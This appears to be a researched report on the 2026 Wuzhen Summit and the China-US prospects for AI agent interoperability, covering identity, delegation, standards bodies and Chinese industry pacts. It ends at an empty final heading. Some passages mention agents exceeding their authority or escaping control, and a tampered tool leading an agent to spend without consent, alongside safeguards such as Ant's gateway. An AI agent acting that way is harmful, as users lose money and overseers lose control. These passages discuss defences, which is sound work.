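# The 2026 Wuzhen Summit and China-US cooperation on AI agent interoperability

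## What it means for AI agents to work together

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out tasks for a user, calling tools, services or other agents. Interoperability is the ability of agents from different makers to find, understand and work with one another without engineers writing special code for each pairing. Chinese and US companies make the strongest AI models, so standards committees and diplomats, as well as engineers, are now considering whether an agent from one country can deal with an agent from the other. The question came up in November 2026 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, a town in eastern China. Debora Comparin, who co-chairs a group on agent identity at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, went there to learn how Chinese agents could work with systems developed elsewhere, according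 to People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026).

### Agents and chatbots

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, date the disagreement to the 1970s and find that even the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI describes an agent as a system that independently accomplishes tasks on a user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes a language model directing its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent treat being an agent as a matter of degree, measured by how far a system interacts with its environment, learns, acts without guidance, pursues goals and stays consistent over time.

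*ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, defines an agent as a system that keeps a persistent state between interactions, draws up multi-step plans, calls external tools and acts without a human approving every step. A chatbot, under this definition, has neither the tools nor the persistent state. Many chat products now have both, so the same product can often be used as either a chatbot or an agent. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, gives the example of a request for a weekend of good theatre and cheap food in Beijing. A chatbot would reply with an itinerary, while an agent would book and pay for the tables and tickets.

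The related term "agentic AI" has a less consistent meaning. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* generally uses it to mean a system of several coordinated agents that divide up a complex task, while the ITU uses "agentic AI" and "AI agent" interchangeably in the founding document of Comparin's group.

### Booking a room for $400

Suppose a traveller in Hangzhou types one sentence telling a Chinese company's agent to book a room for at most $400 through a US hotel chain's agent. Many things then have to go right for the booking to succeed.

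The traveller's agent must find the hotel's agent and learn what it can do, a step that engineers call agent discovery. Without it, the traveller's agent can reach only the hotels whose systems its maker has connected by hand.

The next step is authentication, which means proving that a party is who or what it claims to be. It depends on agent identity, a verifiable record of which agent is acting and who is responsible for it. Both sides need this proof because an impostor could pose as the hotel and take the $400, or pose as a traveller's agent and fill the hotel with bookings that nobody will honour. The ITU's *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs* lists this kind of identity spoofing among the main risks.

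The hotel also needs evidence of delegation, which is the passing of limited authority from a person to an agent, or from one agent to another. Here the authority is limited to one room and $400. If the hotel cannot check those limits, it cannot tell whether the traveller wanted a booking or the agent made it in error. The hotel must also handle authorization, which means deciding what an authenticated party may do. The chain might let the visiting agent see rates and reserve a room but not open another guest's reservation. If it cannot restrict access in this way, it must either refuse all outside agents or give each of them full access.

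Then the two agents exchange messages about dates, room type and price. If they have no common format, the request fails or, worse, goes through with an error, as when the hotel's system reads a limit of $400 for the stay as $400 a night. Next, a payment must go from a Chinese account to a US merchant. If it fails, the hotel releases the room and the traveller arrives to find none. Last, somebody must keep a record of what each agent did and on whose authority. Without this record, if the bill shows the wrong charge, the traveller, the Chinese company and the hotel chain can blame one another and none of them can prove what happened.

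Engineers have got much further with some of these steps than with others. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of technical standards and regulations, rates authentication as the most mature. Delegation works when authority is passed on only once, usually through OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may use one's account. The user agrees, a server issues a token (a piece of data that shows what its holder may do), and the service checks the token before it acts. But the traveller's agent might hand the search to a travel agent, which contacts the hotel's agent, which calls on a payment agent, and *AI Identity* finds no standard that deals with such a chain. *AIP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agent identity, addresses this problem. It uses attenuation, which means that each agent can pass on less authority than it received but never more. A $400 limit could be lowered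 to $350 on the way to the hotel but not raised to $500.

In *Approaches to Agentic AI Identity Management*, a talk at an ITU workshop in June, Fayad (2026) split identity into six layers. In the hotel case, these would be the traveller, the company behind the agent, the agent itself (its model, type and version), what it may do, whom it acts for and how far that authority extends, and the resulting transaction. Fayad criticised existing standards for each covering only one layer.

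The US government's own project doesn't cover the hotel's situation either. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed testing identity standards on agents that work inside an enterprise, where the owner can see and control them. They left outside agents from untrusted sources for a possible later round. That group would include an unknown company's agent contacting a US hotel chain from Hangzhou.

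### Format, identity and permission

"Interoperability" can mean a shared message format, a shared way to prove identity, or legal permission to connect. The booking needs all three, but any one can exist without the others.

The best-known message formats belong to two protocols, which are published sets of rules for the form and order of messages between two systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), started by Anthropic, connects an AI application to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects one agent to another. *AIP* objects that both "define how agents communicate but not who they are". This criticism is slightly overstated for MCP, which uses OAuth to grant access, as Booth and colleagues point out. But a token that gives an agent access to the hotel's booking system does not by itself show the hotel which company is responsible for the agent's mistakes.

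Programs can also prove their identity without sharing a common format. SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs, lets a server check which program is calling. The hotel's server could accept such a credential as genuine but be unable to interpret the request that came with it. It would also have to trust the credential's issuer, and Fayad lists trust between organisations among the things SPIFFE still lacks.

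Even an agent that is technically able to use an app needs permission to do so, as a Chinese phone showed. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released a handset with ByteDance's Doubao agent built into the operating system. The agent looked at the screen and tapped it as a person would, so it needed no shared message format and no cooperation from the apps. Sacks recounts that within days several of China's biggest apps had blocked it, including the messaging and payments app WeChat, the shopping site Taobao and the payment service Alipay. Li, Lv and Zheng (2025) reported in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* that WeChat warned users of an abnormal login environment and logged them out. Banks also objected that they could not distinguish the agent's taps from the owner's, since the phone had no way of showing who was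 acting.

In the US, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an assistant in its Comet browser that shops on Amazon through customers' own accounts. Amazon alleged that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent. A district court barred the assistant in March 2026, but an appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under federal or Californian anti-hacking law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused in September to reverse its decision. For now, the assistant may keep shopping on Amazon without an agreed message format or an identity that Amazon can check.

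The ruling would give the Chinese agent little protection, though. It covers only the anti-hacking statutes and leaves Amazon free to sue for breach of its terms of service. It also depended on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Comet's assistant instead sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity and gets instructions back. An agent that books through another agent would more likely connect server to server, and the judges acknowledged that direct contact might change the result. A hotel chain that offers a public booking agent has presumably agreed to some contact of this kind, but its government or the traveller's may still forbid it.

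### Who writes the rules

Three kinds of body write technical rules for agents, and few of their texts have any legal force of their own.

In China, expert committees draft national standards and a state agency issues them. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) reported seven for agents in June, covering how agents identify themselves, find one another, collaborate and call tools. Some Chinese standards are mandatory, but those labeled GB/Z are voluntary guidance. The US government leaves most of the drafting to industry. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, convenes companies and publishes guidance. It took public comments on the identity draft from February to April 2026 and plans to follow it with a voluntary practice guide for companies. A voluntary national standard becomes compulsory when a law, a regulator or a government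 contract requires it.

Intergovernmental bodies have states as members, and the ITU also admits companies. Its technical standards, called Recommendations, start in study groups of experts. Once a study group agrees that a draft is mature, all members have four weeks to comment. If they raise only editorial points or none at all, the draft is approved. Otherwise, the experts revise it and open a three-week review, and if there are still objections, the draft returns to the study group. According to the ITU's *Standards approval*, states and companies take part in this procedure on equal terms, and it takes two months on average, compared with about four years before the mid-1990s. Texts with regulatory implications go through an older, slower procedure. ITU conferences and meetings make almost every decision by consensus, but if there is a vote, only member states can take part.

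ITU Recommendations are not binding until a country adopts them in its own law. Companies mostly comply anyway, because they want their networks to connect. The texts of an ITU focus group, such as the one on trust and identity for agents that Comparin co-chairs, carry even less weight. They are pre-standardization work, which covers terms, gaps and designs before a formal standard is written.

Open-source foundations and engineering groups have no government backing. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's core protocols, anyone may join the discussion, and working groups decide by "rough consensus" rather than formal votes. Foundations tend to sell membership. The Agentic AI Foundation, which the non-profit Linux Foundation launched in December 2025 with MCP among its first projects, priced platinum membership at $350,000, including a guaranteed seat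 on the governing board and influence over the budget and the choice of new projects. All eight platinum places are taken. A separate technical committee shares in the decisions. By February 2026 the foundation had 146 members and a board chair from Amazon's cloud business. It cannot compel anyone to use MCP, but a company that ignores a widely used protocol loses access to everything that runs on it.

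Official standing does not guarantee that sort of uptake. According to the ITU, Arnaud Taddei, who chairs its study group on security, compares the work needed on agents to the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model of four decades ago. The comparison is less encouraging than he may intend, because although engineers still use OSI's vocabulary of layers, the internet runs on a rival set of protocols, TCP/IP, which came out of US research networks. But the ITU also wrote a standard that is widely used, X.509, which defines the format of the certificates that browsers check whenever they open a secure website.

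### Why firms and states care whose standard wins

Companies make their money from access to customers. China's largest apps keep messages, payments and bookings within their own systems, and an agent that moves freely between them could take over the traffic and data they depend on. One Beijing professor, quoted by Sacks, said the Doubao phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Companies are divided over protocols in the same way. The mapping service Gaode and the office suite Feishu have adopted MCP, while Meituan, which sells tickets and takes restaurant bookings, had not done so as of March 2026 and stayed closed to third-party apps. Internet platforms, phone makers and state-owned telecoms companies are all competing to shape China's rules on data access and authentication. Fayad told the ITU workshop that nobody wins if every platform invents its own identity model. That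 may be true for the industry as a whole, but a platform with enough customers can profit from a closed system as long as it keeps them.

Governments also think the same choices will affect their own companies' prospects. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, presents a fragmented ecosystem as the danger and industry-led standards as the remedy, and its aims include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier." The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, also warned of fragmentation in July, in a proposal for global cooperation that Xinhua published as *智能体互信互联互操作全球合作倡议* (2026). It called for open, non-discriminatory international standards, developed with wide participation by all countries, and for respect for each country's way of governing.

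Both governments want agents to connect, but they differ over who should lead. This difference matters more for identity than for message formats, because anyone can implement a published format without permission. An identity has to come from an issuer that the other side trusts, and the issuer can refuse or revoke it. If US hotels accepted only identities from US issuers, the Chinese company would need a foreign body's approval to book rooms for its own customers. A US hotel chain would likewise need Chinese approval if China required every agent that deals with Chinese users to register there.

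## What was said and issued at the Wuzhen Summit in November 2026

### The conference and its critics

The Chinese government uses the Wuzhen Summit to present its ideas about the internet to foreigners, and the 2026 programme included a forum on agents. China has organised the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen every year since 2014, according to China Daily's *WIC Wuzhen Summit* (2026). In 2022 the conference became an international organisation headquartered in Beijing, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026). It remains close to the state, and its secretary-general, Ren Xianliang, is a former deputy head of the CAC. Foreign researchers also work in it. In 2025 its AI committee released a report from a safety programme that Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance,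 lead together, according to China Daily (2025).

President Xi Jinping used the 2015 summit to propose a "community with a shared future in cyberspace", a phrase that still appears in the conference's themes. Reporters Without Borders called for a boycott of the summit, and Amnesty International urged technology companies to reject China's doctrine of internet sovereignty, under which each state decides what people may read and publish online within its borders. Lu Wei, then head of the CAC, answered that "censorship" was the wrong word and that China had learned how to manage the internet from Western countries. The Chinese government still supports the doctrine. In July 2026 it sent the UN a position paper advocating respect for "digital sovereignty", China Daily reports.

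The 2026 summit ran from 2 to 5 November. It drew about 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions and held a record 27 sub-forums, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026). The theme was "Open Source and Openness, Joint Contribution and Shared Benefits". The Paper's *从两个视角，盘点2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会* (2026) points out that this was the first summit theme centred on open source.

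At Wuzhen, "open source" mostly meant open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese companies publish many of them. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, argued at the opening that only open source can make AI widespread. Alibaba has a commercial interest in open source because it gives away its Qwen models and sells the cloud computing to run them. But users outside China also benefit. Xinhua reports that Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google scientist in Uganda, built a farming adviser on Qwen because it handled Ugandan languages better than the alternatives and was cheaper and easier to adapt.

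Some commentators contrasted this openness with American practice. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Beijing research institute, said the US tends toward closed-source development in corporate "silos" (Tao and Chu, 2026, *Open source and practical AI take center stage at Wuzhen Summit*). That fits the leading US models but not agent protocols, since MCP and A2A are both open-source projects that US companies started. Open weights also don't make agents interoperable. Two companies can build agents on the same Qwen model and still have no shared way to exchange a booking or check who is responsible for it.

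### Li Qiang's speech and the Action Initiative

Premier Li Qiang gave the keynote speech on 3 November. He promised that China would promote technology transfer and knowledge sharing and help countries of the Global South build digital infrastructure. According to *从Agent到机器人，乌镇探讨AI治理中国方案* (Xu, 2026), he also warned that algorithms built only for efficiency can trap ordinary workers, and insisted that machines remain tools that people can trust.

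On security, Li said that China respects the legitimate cybersecurity concerns of all countries but opposes stretching the concept of national security too far and creating a "digital iron curtain". He named no country in the speech as China Daily and Xinhua reported it. His audience probably thought of the United States, which had ordered its civilian agencies only days earlier to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from their systems. China is open to the same criticism, because it blocks Google, Facebook and many foreign news sites.

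Li's sentence distinguishes legitimate concerns from overstretch, but the published accounts of the speech include no test for telling them apart. That makes the distinction hard to apply to agents. If a US regulator told hotel chains to refuse bookings from Chinese agents because it could not verify who ran them, Washington would call that a legitimate concern and Beijing would probably call it overstretch.

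The next day, the conference released the summit's main document, the Action Initiative for Jointly Building Global Open Artificial Intelligence. Its 18 proposals fall under four headings: openness and development, security and trustworthiness, dialogue and governance, and mutual benefit and inclusiveness. Cailianshe's *乌镇峰会发布开放AI行动倡议 推动算力数据共建共享* (2026) identifies computing power, data and talent as the resources the initiative focuses on most. According to The Paper, the initiative is addressed to governments, international organisations, companies, technical communities and the public, and treats openness as both a public infrastructure for AI and the starting point for governing it.

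The initiative appeals to so many parties that it commits none of them. The Paper and Science and Technology Daily mention no signatories, deadlines or body to check progress. The initiative is best read as a fairly general statement of China's position. The proposals about agents came from a smaller meeting on the same day.

### The forum on agents

The forum's title named three goals that Chinese officials now routinely list together: mutual trust, connection and interoperability. *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026), an article in Science and Technology Daily, gives the fullest account of the forum. The speakers agreed that agents need new infrastructure, but they had quite different kinds in mind.

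Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, called 2026 the first year of the agent and said agents were placing new demands on the architecture of the internet. He wanted more research into network theory, networks designed for AI from the start, and agents' ability to plan over long periods and act reliably.

Wang Xiaoyun, chief engineer of the state-owned operator China Mobile, said that the internet, which has mainly connected people, machines and objects, will also have to connect agents, data, models and "skills" (packaged abilities that an agent can load). Wang said the number of connections could grow from the hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions or even trillions. Today's internet delivers data on a "best effort" basis, with no guarantee of when each packet will arrive. Wang expects networks to offer different guarantees for high-value services, with limits on delay and on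 jitter, the variation in delay from one packet to the next.

China Mobile would be well placed to sell such guarantees. The case for them is stronger when data centres train a model together, because that requires fast and steady links, as Wang Xiaoyun also said. But an agent booking a hotel room sends only a few short messages, which the existing internet carries well. If the booking fails, the cause is more likely to be a missing identity or a misunderstood request than a slow network.

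Bo Zhaoyi, deputy director of a technical centre under the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Communist Party body behind the CAC, addressed this problem more directly. Bo argued that the "intelligent internet" restructures the network itself and is not just AI applications running on top of it. Large numbers of agents will need identifiers, addresses and ways of discovering one another. Connecting them is not enough, because each agent must also be able to recognise the others and determine whether to trust them. Bo therefore treated identity and interoperability protocols as the basic technical questions.

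If Bo is right that these functions belong in the network, network operators will have a large say in which agents can connect. MCP and A2A, by contrast, run over the ordinary web, so a company can adopt them without asking a network operator for anything.

Chen Liang, a vice-president of Ant Group, which runs Alipay, was less concerned with networks. In Chen's view, the spread of agents is now limited by whether people can entrust tasks to them, rather than by whether agents can complete those tasks. Chen therefore wanted every connection to include identity, authorization and responsibility. That would give the main work to companies that manage accounts and payments, such as Ant.

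Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering raised the hardest objection to all these plans. An ordinary app has fairly fixed functions, so a regulator can inspect it once and have a reasonable idea of what it will do. An agent learns and changes, and it may call on other agents that the regulator never saw. A verified identity shows who released the agent, but not whether it still behaves as it did when approved.

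Wu's own remedy, explained in a later Science and Technology Daily article, *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026), is to check an agent before it acts, audit its behaviour while it acts, and trace the evidence afterwards if something goes wrong. He also proposed a platform for monitoring the security of agents as a whole. Within one country, a regulator could require companies to hand over the necessary records, but a booking between China and the US would leave half of them under another government's law.

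### An initiative and a convention

The forum produced two texts. The first, the Cooperation Initiative on the Innovative Development of the Intelligent Internet, covers both speakers' programmes. One part covers infrastructure: newer internet addressing (IPv6), 5G and 6G mobile networks, satellites and computing power. Another proposes that the parties jointly write open, non-discriminatory and transparent international standards for agent interoperability. The CAC had used the same three adjectives in its global proposal in July.

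The initiative also proposes a trust framework covering discovery, negotiation and execution. In the hotel case, these would be finding the hotel's agent, agreeing on a room and a price, and making the booking. This scope is sensible because a check at the first stage alone would not catch an agent that found the right hotel and then exceeded its limit. But Science and Technology Daily describes no technical design for the framework and names no signatories, foreign or Chinese. Like the Action Initiative, this initiative is a proposal and creates no legal duties.

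The second text, the Self-Discipline Convention on the Development of Agents, does have named backers. Twenty organisations drafted and issued it, and the China Federation of Internet Societies coordinated the work. Kuai Keji's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) names 18 of them, all Chinese. They include the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute; Tencent, Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO, Honor and Douyin; several security companies; and a subsidiary of China Mobile. The convention carries out an instruction in a government policy document on agents to strengthen industry self-discipline.

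Its eight measures cover trust systems, connection infrastructure, interoperability, security, governance, users' rights, use in industry and wide access to the technology. In the infrastructure measure, which is the most technical, the signatories undertake to develop ways to register and look up agents, describe and discover what they can do, translate a user's intent from one system to another, route messages, meter the resources used and make protocols compatible. The aim is to make it easier to find and connect to an agent on another platform.

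On security, they promise to assess risks in advance, monitor agents as they run and cut them off when they behave abnormally. They also promise to share information about risks and to try to ensure that models, plug-ins and skills come from reliable sources. The failures that concern them include agents exceeding their authority, leaking private data or escaping control.

The wording on interoperability is more guarded. According to Science and Technology Daily, the signatories agree to open up their capabilities, adapt their interfaces and reduce barriers "in an orderly way", while respecting one another's intellectual property and legitimate interests and negotiating as equals. The caution probably reflects a dispute between signatories. The apps that blocked ByteDance's Doubao phone in December 2025 belong to Tencent, Alibaba and Ant, and Douyin is part of ByteDance, so both sides of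 that dispute have signed the convention. If it resumed, ByteDance could cite the convention's promise to reduce barriers, and Tencent could answer that keeping an unknown agent out of WeChat protects its legitimate interests.

The convention's signatories say they will take the lead in carrying it out and accept supervision by industry bodies and the public, but no account of the text mentions a penalty. A commentary from the company-data firm Tianyancha, which DoNews republished as *智能体自律公约发布，跨系统协作重视信任与安全* (2026), states that the convention has no compulsory force. It suggests three tests: whether users know what they have authorised, whether the companies keep records of the important steps, and whether somebody can find and stop an operation that goes wrong. An outsider could check all three on a real product, so passing them would be better evidence of progress than further signatures.

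Getting companies to sign a pact is fairly easy. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports that the Internet Society of China had already released a pact in July on how agents handle personal data, with Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance's cloud service Volcengine and 27 other companies among the first to sign. Voluntary pacts like this can still matter in China, where companies have reason to expect that a regulator may later turn them into rules, but they put no such pressure on a US company that hasn't signed.

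The technology is also at an early stage. Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT, told Science and Technology Daily that links between agents on different platforms, particularly agents with different owners, are still in technical validation. He wants an organisation with public credibility to provide identity management and other common services. By his account, nobody has yet shown that connecting agents in this way pays for itself, and he wants trials in specific settings to test demand, efficiency and cost. The forum did launch a platform for registering agents and looking up their identities.

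### Trusting an agent with a bank account

Executives at a separate forum on AI governance spent more time on the user's side of the problem. Wen Jia, Alibaba's head of public affairs, asked why she should give an agent her bank account and password. In answer, she recalled that early online shoppers did not trust sellers to deliver, so Alipay held the buyer's money until the goods arrived. But she said mobile payment spread mainly because the Chinese public trusted the government's ability to regulate it, and less because of this mechanism or the company's good name.

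That account is persuasive for a domestic market but not encouraging for cross-border agents. The traveller in Hangzhou may trust Chinese regulators to deal with a Chinese company that loses the $400. But those regulators have no comparable power over a hotel chain in the US, and US regulators have none over the company that made the agent. Handling such losses across borders would require some agreement between the two systems, or a payment company that both sides trust.

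Ant has built part of the technical solution. Zhang Wu, a security specialist there, gave Xu the example of an agent that buys coffee every Monday. To do this, the agent must use an account, call an outside service and pay. If the model hallucinates an instruction, or if somebody has tampered with a tool it relies on, the agent could spend money without the user's agreement.

Ant's system, called APASS, separates the agent's ability to act from control of the account. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and never receives the user's login details. Its requests to outside services go through a gateway, which checks them against the task, time and amount the user authorised. For a standing order such as the Monday coffee, the user sets these limits in advance. An agent with a corrupted tool could still ask to buy fifty coffees, but the gateway should refuse to pay for them.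 The system also keeps a record the user can inspect.

This works as long as everyone involved accepts the gateway's decisions. Xu notes that agents from different companies use different clouds, account protocols and outside services, and that the companies still need common standards for identity, permissions and responsibility. A US hotel chain would have to decide whether a check by Ant's gateway was good enough, and would need a way to confirm that the check had happened.

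Foreign executives at Wuzhen described similar needs. A vice-president for cybersecurity at Siemens told Science and Technology Daily that a trustworthy agent needs a verified identity, a clear purpose, defined permissions and a responsible party, with closer human supervision for riskier tasks. His list shares much with the layers of identity that Fayad set out at the ITU workshop in June. Isabel Ge Mahe, who runs Apple's business in Greater China, argued for protecting privacy by handling as many requests as possible on the user's own device, so that less personal data leaves it. This can limit the data shared while planning a trip, but the hotel will still need the guest's name.

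### What Comparin said

Debora Comparin made her remarks to one newspaper, the state-run Global Times, on the sidelines of the opening ceremony on 3 November, the day before the forum on agents. It was her first visit to the summit. The newspaper used her remarks in two articles.

The first, *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (Tao and Yin, 2026), appeared that evening and quotes her as saying that the two countries, both leaders in AI, "absolutely need constructive cooperation". The second, which People's Daily Online republished on 6 November, has "we absolutely need constructive cooperation". The difference is small, but the first version refers to the two countries, while the "we" in the second could include her own group and everyone else who works on standards.

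The articles also differ on what the cooperation would cover. Tao and Yin write that she called it essential to the development of AI worldwide, particularly in open source and standardisation. The later article is more specific, saying she suggested that Chinese and US companies can work with European partners on protocols and safeguards so that agents can be deployed securely and interact across platforms. Both articles paraphrase her on this point. If the later one is accurate, she had in mind technical work among companies from three regions, which is much more modest than an agreement between the Chinese and US governments.

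She told Tao and Yin that China is "very advanced in AI, including agentic AI", and that its range of capabilities, from making chips to training models, puts it in a fairly unique position. She also said she was looking forward to learning more about Chinese companies in her field.

Tao Mingyang reported both articles, so the second does not independently confirm the first, and no outlet is known to have carried the remarks except the Global Times and those that republish it. There is little reason to doubt that she made them, since the co-chair of an international group on agent identity would naturally want the two leading countries to take part. But the Global Times is a state newspaper that was presenting China as the champion of openness, so it had every reason to select this part of what she said.

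Few others at the summit singled out China and the US. The newspaper interviewed two Chinese commentators for the later article, but neither was talking about agent standards. The technology analyst Liu Dingding said "both sides" could benefit from complementary strengths, and Chen Jing of a Beijing research institute warned that US chip controls and investment scrutiny could raise costs and fragment supply chains.

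Most of the foreign guests called for cooperation in general terms. Spain's second deputy prime minister, Yolanda Díaz, wanted open-source, inclusive AI that benefits everyone. Li Junhua, a UN under-secretary-general, asked the delegates to turn openness from a principle into practical results, and John Hoffman of GSMA Ltd, part of the mobile operators' trade association, wanted a future that is "open by default" and "trusted by design". The Paper reports a more concrete proposal from John Higgins, who chairs an international association on AI governance. He called for common evaluations, test methods that countries can share, and certificates recognised across borders. Chinese and US agents would need something like this, but Higgins was speaking about AI safety worldwide.

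Some of the appeals for cooperation also criticised Washington. Tao and Chu quote He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, who favoured a multilateral framework and warned against exclusive groupings in digital technology. Just before quoting him, their article describes a plan by the Quad (the US, India, Japan and Australia) to spend more than $85 million on access to "trusted" AI in the Indo-Pacific.

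Xinhua named no American official in its report on the opening. Science and Technology Daily reported that ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries met at the summit, but did not list the countries. The Chinese press described only a corporate American presence.

### Agents, robots and US companies at the expo

The Light of Internet Expo, which ran alongside the talks, featured 671 companies and institutions from 54 countries and regions, according to Tao and Chu. Tao (2026) reports in *Wuzhen expo showcases China's broader AI integration, other digital advances* that more than 460 companies took part in the physical exhibition.

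Visitors could give tasks to WorkBuddy, Tencent's office agent, and watch it call tools and produce results. DBAPP Security showed "digital employees", agents that look for weaknesses in computer systems and review code. A hospital in Hangzhou presented a system for liver disease that covers care from screening to follow-up and imitates a team of specialists conferring on a patient. In Guangming Daily's article *智涌乌镇，触摸未来* (2026), a doctor in Zhejiang province said some local hospitals there already use the system.

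Robots drew crowds as well. Some boxed and danced, while others filled prescriptions, tidied rooms or carried goods. One company had recorded professional masseurs with motion-capture equipment and trained robotic arms to copy the pressure, angle and path of their hands. A visitor who tried the robotic massage said it felt as good as one from an experienced masseur.

The liver system comes closest of the exhibits to agents working together, since it consists of several agents with different roles. But a single team developed it and could choose every format and permission. Interoperability is harder because the hotel's engineers and the traveller's have never met and may not trust each other.

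Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft were among the exhibitors. Intel brought workstations and PCs built to run agents, and told the Global Times that it is working with Chinese partners on visual quality inspection and safety checks, People's Daily Online reports. The organisers chose 20 winners for the conference's technology awards from more than 430 entries from 43 countries and regions. The winners included Intel for its third-generation Core Ultra processor, AMD's Chinese arm for its Ryzen AI Max+ processor and Microsoft's Chinese arm for Copilot Cowork, a productivity tool. AMD and IBM were among 15 companies that received a separate award for their contribution to the internet.

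The presence of Intel and AMD at Wuzhen is better evidence of trade between China and the United States than of progress towards common rules for agents. Both companies plainly still want Chinese customers, and the organisers want them to keep coming. Intel and AMD can sell processors for running agents whether or not those agents can interact with anyone abroad.

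## China's proposals, national standards and registry for agents

### The CAC's ten points

In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, almost four months before the Wuzhen summit, the CAC presented its plan for connecting agents across borders. Xinhua reports that the CAC presented it at the World AI Conference, together with unnamed "relevant parties". The plan, called the Global Cooperation Initiative on agent trust, connection and interoperability, has ten short points. It invites anyone who shares its vision to join, but the full text, which the business outlet Yicai published the same day, contains no deadlines and sets up no body to carry it out.

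Several points would cause little trouble for a US company or the US government. Point 1 calls for countries to spend more on research into agent identity and cross-platform links. Point 5 supports participation by small companies, research institutes and open-source communities alongside large companies. Point 6 calls for safety rules that cover an agent's whole life, from research to daily operation. Point 10 is a promise to help children, older people, disabled people and people with few skills learn to use AI. Point 8 calls for infrastructure, open-source tools, training and money for developing countries. It specifies no amounts, so it is also easy to accept for now.

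Point 4 gives priority to using agents against climate change, disease, poverty and unequal education. It also lists "social governance" among the uses of connected agents. An American official might question that phrase, because in Chinese official language it covers public order and policing as well as local services.

US companies and their government would probably disagree about point 2, on standards. It calls for open, non-discriminatory and transparent international standards that make agents' interfaces, protocols, vocabulary and procedures compatible, with an open process for testing and revising them. A US hotel chain would benefit because its engineers could build one interface for both Chinese and American agents. But point 2 also calls for the standards to be based on wide participation by all countries, which suits the ITU, whose members are states, better than the industry-led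 bodies that NIST favours.

The word "non-discriminatory" is a problem for both governments. It may mean only that any company can implement the standard, which is already true of MCP and A2A. If it also means that a country may not reject an agent because of its maker's nationality, Washington would have to give up restrictions it regards as security measures, and Beijing would have to let a US company register an agent in China on the same terms as a Chinese company.

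Point 3 proposes shared infrastructure for agents, with low barriers to joining, but does not specify who would own or run it. This hardly matters for a message format, but the operator of a shared registry could see which companies' agents look for one another. Neither government is likely to leave that information with an operator the other controls.

Under point 7, countries would respect the differences between their data-protection systems and let data flow across borders in a "secure, compliant and orderly" way. The US government could accept this as written because each side would keep its own laws, but for the same reason the point would resolve very little. In the earlier example, the Chinese company must send the traveller's name to the US to book the room. Because data flows must be "compliant", that transfer would still be subject to China's existing rules on exporting data.

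The US government would be most likely to reject point 9, which calls for respect for each country's model of government and choice of values, and warns against "one-way export", presumably of Western rules and norms. It would be reluctant to sign a text that treats censorship as a choice of values. A hotel chain could accept this point, because it wants paying guests and doesn't care which political questions a guest's agent refuses to answer.

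### From a policy to seven documents

Ten weeks before the Shanghai proposal, on 8 May, the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology jointly issued a domestic policy on how companies should use and develop agents. Ma reports in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* that the policy calls for implementing key national standards, including protocols for connecting agents. The trade outlet Forkast reports that it also set a target of 70% adoption in smart terminals, such as phones, by 2027. That target gives ministries a reason to care about disputes like the one over ByteDance's phone, because an agent is of little use if most big apps block it.

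The standards, GB/Z 185-2026, are a series of guidance documents on connecting agents. Their drafting began before the policy. At the 2025 World AI Conference, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state body, and more than 80 other organisations announced that they would develop agent protocols together. In December 2025, 27 organisations joined the first pilot, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom. The institute led the drafting. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) reports that more than 70 companies were involved, while Ma counts more than 30 organisations and names only Chinese ones.

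On 26 June the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) presented the series to the press. Zhu Meina, a deputy director-general there, said it was meant to address three problems: agents work only within their makers' own systems, traceability is weak, and innovation is expensive. She also said that there was no international consensus on agent identity yet and that China was moving to fill the gap, according to *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. SESEC and the ministry both list seven documents in the series, although Ma's headline gives eight.

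### How an agent is registered, found and put to work

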